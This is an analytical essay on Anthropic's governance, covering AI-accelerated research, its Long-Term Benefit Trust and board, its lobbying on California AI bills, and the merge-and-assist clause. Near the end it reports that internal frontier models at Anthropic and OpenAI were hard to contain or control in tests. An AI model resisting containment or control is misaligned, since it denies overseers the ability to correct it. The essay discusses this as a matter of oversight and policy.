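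Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its assessment of Anthropic, thought the company had already crossed this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Anthropic said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future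 models.

These findings make the 2023 investor pitch more plausible than it looked at the time. If a company's models help it build better models, an early lead can grow, and rivals have more reason to fear falling behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then improve theirs. He doesn't treat RSI as inevitable, and writes that the labs could choose to stop or others could stop them.

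### Later verdicts on the founders and on racing

The harshest version of the acceleration argument includes what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. In a 2025 essay, a LessWrong writer called Anthropic's leading researchers "moderate accelerationists". At OpenAI, Amodei and several future co-founders had scaled up the GPT models and published research on how performance improves with size, which the writer thinks drew competitors' attention to the method. They then left to found a company that competed on capabilities. The writer argues that each of these steps brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing they did later could make up for it.

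Mowshowitz did not reach that verdict in 2023, when he was willing to credit Anthropic with some success in the race to safety. The essay's writer also judges the company's conduct since its founding much more harshly than Mowshowitz did. The writer thinks Anthropic's minimal voluntary policies entrenched a race to the bottom, and condemns its lobbying, its weak oversight and its work for the US military. The writer makes only small concessions, considering the company's later actions harmful but less so than its founding, and finding no major advance over the state of the art in the releases discussed. The writer also grants that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but still considers its releases reckless.

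Some of the history in the essay also supports Anthropic's case. Google's executives didn't greatly increase their investment in language models after OpenAI released GPT-3, and declared a "code red" only after ChatGPT. If a popular product alarms a rival much more than a research result does, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 was more valuable than the essay allows.

By January 2026, Mowshowitz no longer treated Anthropic's racing as an open question. In 2023 he had suspected that the investors' version of the company might be the true one. In his response to *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that Amodei essentially affirmed his commitment to racing and ruled out doing much about it. Amodei had called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", though he saw a path to slight moderation. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei didn't even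 discuss building the capacity to slow down later, a harsher criticism than any in the 2023 post. His overall opinion of Anthropic still improved slightly, partly because he thought people should already have taken its commitment to racing into account. He also agreed with Amodei about restricting chip exports to China and strongly praised Claude's new constitution.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

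None of this shows whether Anthropic has brought dangerous AI closer, because nobody knows how fast its rivals would have moved without it. Suppose competition from Anthropic made OpenAI release each model two months earlier, but Amodei and his colleagues would have sped up each release by three months if they had stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic's founding would then have slowed OpenAI by a month. If the two numbers were reversed, it would have sped OpenAI up by a month. In both cases, observers would have seen OpenAI hurrying to keep up with Anthropic.

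Anthropic is now one of the fastest labs in the field, but that doesn't settle the matter either, because without it the same researchers, chips and money might have gone to another lab. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, made a similar point in reply to the 2025 essay. He thought that if he had declined to invest, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. He admitted that investing had signalled approval and that this had given him pause, but it wasn't obvious to him that the world would be better if he had refused.

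Another commenter objected that critics think too much about speed. If everyone who worries about AI refuses to build it, the commenter argued, the main effect is to leave the work to people who worry less, and any delay is a smaller side effect. Amodei gave Roose a similar moral answer. The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay would be and how differently the worried people behave once they are in charge. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause suggests that competition can shrink that difference.

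It is also unclear whether OpenAI and DeepMind would have published safety frameworks for the British summit without Anthropic's example. Internal records of why they adopted those frameworks, and of why OpenAI and Google chose their release dates, would help show how much they were reacting to Anthropic. Those records would be much less useful for working out what Amodei's team would have built if it had stayed at OpenAI.

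## What could make the company hold back: the Trust, the law and a promise to step aside

Competition gives Anthropic reasons to hurry, so Mowshowitz also considers whether the Trust, government regulation or a promise to help a careful rival, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could make it stop. In July 2023, Anthropic was still setting up the Trust, seemed to him half-hearted about regulation, and had made no such promise.

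### What the trustees can do

Anthropic gave the Trust class T shares, which pay no dividends and which the trustees can't sell. Their main use is to elect and remove directors. Under the 2023 plan the Trust would choose one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set a four-year limit for reaching that majority.

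The five trustees receive modest pay and no equity, so they would lose no money if a pause ruined Anthropic's share price. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the Trust's design as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain the rest of it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees receive advance notice of some major decisions and can request information, though Anthropic may withhold some of it, such as confidential customer data. They must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees, but Anthropic's executives can't veto the trustees' choice.

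Mowshowitz calls this "a great move" and thinks it is good practice for alignment. Anthropic's leaders had to work out what they valued, choose people who would act on it, and then give up control over them, with only one chance to get it right. Developers will face a similar task with an AI too capable for them to correct. The Trust is a somewhat easier case, because the lawyers built in ways to change it later, and nobody knows how to build the same into such an AI.

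Mowshowitz vouched for only one of the first five trustees, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. He didn't know the others, and noted that many came from effective altruism. He also wanted a director who was more convinced of the danger, and suggested Jaan Tallinn, or himself if Anthropic liked.

Mowshowitz doubts whether the Trust would control the board and whether the board would control Anthropic. He asks how easily the Trust could find three directors who won't split. The Amodeis already hold two votes, so on a board of five they would win 3–2 if one of the Trust's three directors sided with them.

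But the Vox profile, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, says that the Trust would gain the right to fill Daniela Amodei's seat. Dario Amodei would then be sure only of his own vote. The other director from outside the Trust would be Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital, who represented investors. Amodei could still win with Razavi and one defector from the Trust's directors, but he would depend on an ally he hadn't chosen. If the Trust left his sister in her seat, he might need only Razavi.

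Mowshowitz was right to ask whether a board really controls its company. Four months later, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but couldn't make the decision last. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that the board fired him on 17 November 2023. Staff revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

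### Who can overrule the Trust

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the labs' safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, made the most detailed criticism of the Trust's legal powers. His *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) starts from a provision, described by the Trust's own lawyers, that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this a failsafe and say the required majority grows over time, but they don't say how large it is.

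Stein-Perlman argued that stockholders might never need to use this power, because trustees who know that investors can abolish the Trust may avoid doing anything investors dislike. He accepted that someone may need to overrule the trustees if they behave badly. But he objected to Anthropic keeping the trust agreement private, and suspected it did so because the terms would look bad.

He softened somewhat after studying a document that Anthropic had to file in Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that an independent person had reassured him about one apparent loophole, a provision that lets large stockholders enforce the trust agreement. This is apparently normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules. He also tentatively came to think that the threshold for changing the Trust's shares was reasonable. He still wanted Anthropic to publish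 the agreement, or at least to let an outsider he trusted read it.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) found nothing in the certificate that lets shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share into an ordinary one requires the Trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the Trust must therefore be in the trust agreement, which remained private. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that describes Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

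An Anthropic employee defended the Trust on LessWrong, writing that the trustees' right to appoint most of the board can't change without their approval, except through some extremely difficult amendments. Anthropic consults the trustees on changes to its scaling policy and sends them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. The employee saw nothing wrong with taking a few months to find a good director, because the trustees are a backstop and don't manage the company day to day.

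The critic in that exchange accepted that the Trust had strong legal powers but doubted that it used them much. He wanted full-time trustees, and an alignment researcher who reported to them and whom Anthropic couldn't fire. He also wanted Amodei to tell staff that he wouldn't manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they shouldn't either. This last request seems the most valuable, because it deals with what went wrong at OpenAI. He still thought Anthropic was the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, but he credited its executives for that.

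### The board in 2026

By then Anthropic had enlarged the board to seven. In April 2026 it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, had given Trust-appointed directors a majority. This met the four-year limit, though Time had reported in 2024 that the Trust would be able to choose three of five directors by November of that year.

The Trust's majority lasted about five weeks. Jay Kreps, the first director the Trust had appointed, resigned in May. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston pointed out that this left three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by stockholders. Common shareholders elected both Amodeis, so Mowshowitz's assumption about their two votes was correct. According to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties under the rules in force before the stock offering. He would therefore win if directors voted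 according to who had chosen them. The Trust could have regained its majority by filling Kreps's seat, but the seat was still empty in late October.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders share a single class F share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it.

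This changes Stein-Perlman's worry, because if the trust agreement counts votes in the same way, outside investors can't assemble a supermajority without the founders. The Trust would then be safer from outside investors but more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to check.

The Trust also lacks full control over one of its four seats, that of a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. If the Trust nominates someone for this seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

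So Mowshowitz's earlier vote count also applies to the larger board. The founders' three directors need only the designated director's vote to win 4–3, and the founders have some influence over who that director is if employees back them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the Trust to run it after that.

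He also thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports this view. Christiano left in 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the four trustees in October 2026: Stubbs, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. A fifth, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August for an executive job at Anthropic, which is awkward for a body meant to oversee the company independently.

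Bernanke joined in mid-2026, and Anthropic presented him mainly as an expert on how AI will affect the economy. But he had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz wanted someone worried about AI on the board, and the endorsement brings Bernanke closer to that than his career suggests.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors more freedom to hold back. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story, the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had a duty to sell, even if they thought he would be a bad owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. The same freedom would protect Anthropic's directors if they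 gave up profits to delay a model, but it wouldn't require them to do so. Experts also told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in judging what benefits the public.

### Regulation with enough force

In 2023, Mowshowitz doubted that voluntary restraint would be enough. He wanted Anthropic to seek rules with "sufficient bite to keep us alive", and contrasted the company with Altman, whom he called a strong advocate of preparing to stop or aggressively regulate frontier model training. That May, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models.

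Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic was already a little out of date when he published it on 25 July. The same day, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the law should require testing and audits during training, and that models should have to meet certain standards before release. This was close to what Mowshowitz wanted, though Anthropic's later lobbying was much more cautious.

The main test was SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and provide reasonable assurance that their models wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued them before any harm occurred. Anthropic said it would support the bill if legislators amended it. It opposed both penalties before harm was imminent and a new state agency to set safety standards, arguing that nobody yet knew the best practices. Anthropic had found its own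 scaling policy full of ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product.

That is a good reason to keep detailed technical rules out of the law, but a weaker one for waiting until a catastrophe is close before suing anyone, because a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. After legislators accepted most of Anthropic's requests, the company wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should make the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

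The two companies also differed over SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI did not and had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Altman had changed his position considerably by then, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. The contrast Mowshowitz drew between the companies had reversed, mostly because OpenAI retreated. Anthropic's support for SB 53 doesn't resolve his complaint about force, because the law doesn't let the state block a dangerous model.

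In 2025, Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, but said that such laws should focus narrowly on transparency. OpenAI had asked the White House to override state rules in return for voluntary cooperation. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies had agreed, under voluntary federal commitments, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Amodei's 2023 proposals had included audits, but he wanted the law to require them.

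### Whether to trust the leadership

A 2025 essay on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum used this record to argue that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. The essay says that Anthropic tried to kill SB 1047 as well as weaken it, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder, pushed a congressman to override state laws. Clark also warned that fines under New York's RAISE Act were a real risk to smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers spending over $100 million on computing power. The essay calls his warning a lie, and the bill's sponsor called it misleading.

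The essay also reports that some departing employees signed agreements not to criticize Anthropic or reveal that they had signed. In July 2024, after Oliver Habryka made these terms public, Anthropic said it was dropping them. The writer found that Anthropic's scaling policy no longer included a commitment to plan the company's finances for a possible pause, and that Anthropic had not announced the removal.

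The strongest of these charges rest on documents or on confirmation from former employees. The claims about private lobbying are harder to check because the writer relies partly on unnamed sources. The writer also concedes that other AI companies behaved much worse over SB 1047, and attributes the difference to Anthropic's need to look good to its own staff. If that is true, employees were already restraining the company a little.

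One commenter argued that a plot to deceive Anthropic's staff was extremely implausible, since so many of them had left OpenAI in protest at such behaviour. The commenter thought it more likely that the leaders meant well but had biased beliefs, described events in ways that suited them, or failed to supervise colleagues who cared less about the mission. Mowshowitz agreed that this was closer to the real concern and hoped for governance that didn't depend on trusting the leaders. Either explanation makes a strong Trust more valuable, because well-meaning executives can also talk themselves into an unsafe release.

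### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter deals more directly with the pressure to release, through what Mowshowitz calls the merge-and-assist clause. OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Amodei championed the clause while at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz finds it conspicuous that Anthropic never adopted it.

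Mowshowitz guesses that a promise to step aside looks less attractive to a company that expects to be behind, especially if it distrusts the leader. But he thinks cooperation matters most in that situation, because if Anthropic keeps chasing a careless rival, the rival has to hurry just when it most needs time for safety work.

This argument goes further than the clause, which applies only to a project that OpenAI considers careful and whose values it shares. A company could satisfy the clause without ever helping a rival it distrusts. There is a good reason for that limit. Suppose a careless lab is six months ahead of a careful one. If the careful lab stops competing, the leader could spend those six months on safety. If the careful lab also hands over its researchers and chips, the leader may finish sooner, and nobody outside it will be able to show that a safer approach works.

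Mowshowitz's argument therefore supports stopping more strongly than assisting. Even stopping helps only if the leader uses the time well and no third company takes the careful lab's place. For such a promise to be useful, the leader would have to slow down in return and let outsiders check that it had.

OpenAI has not publicly stepped aside for anyone under the clause, and Anthropic has not publicly adopted a similar one. With several labs close together, each can say that no other project is clearly going to build AGI first, and they can disagree about which of them is safety-conscious.

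### Models that staff don't want to release

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, a situation in which these restraints might matter. The models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

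Suppose Anthropic's executives wanted to release such a model and the trustees objected. The trustees would receive reports on it first and could warn the board. If the directors ignored them, the trustees could replace some of the directors, but a dispute over the designated seat might go to an employee vote. That vote could strengthen the Trust in this case because many employees might share the trustees' fears, although it looks like a weakness when staff are loyal to the founders.

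A decision to keep training would be harder for the trustees to catch, because the reports the employee described on LessWrong come before a release. SB 53 requires developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials might learn of the danger, but the law gives them no power to halt the training. A promise like OpenAI's wouldn't help much if both companies had models they couldn't control. Neither would have a safe project to join, so they would have to agree to stop together. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't adopt the other measures in a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" unless the whole industry does.
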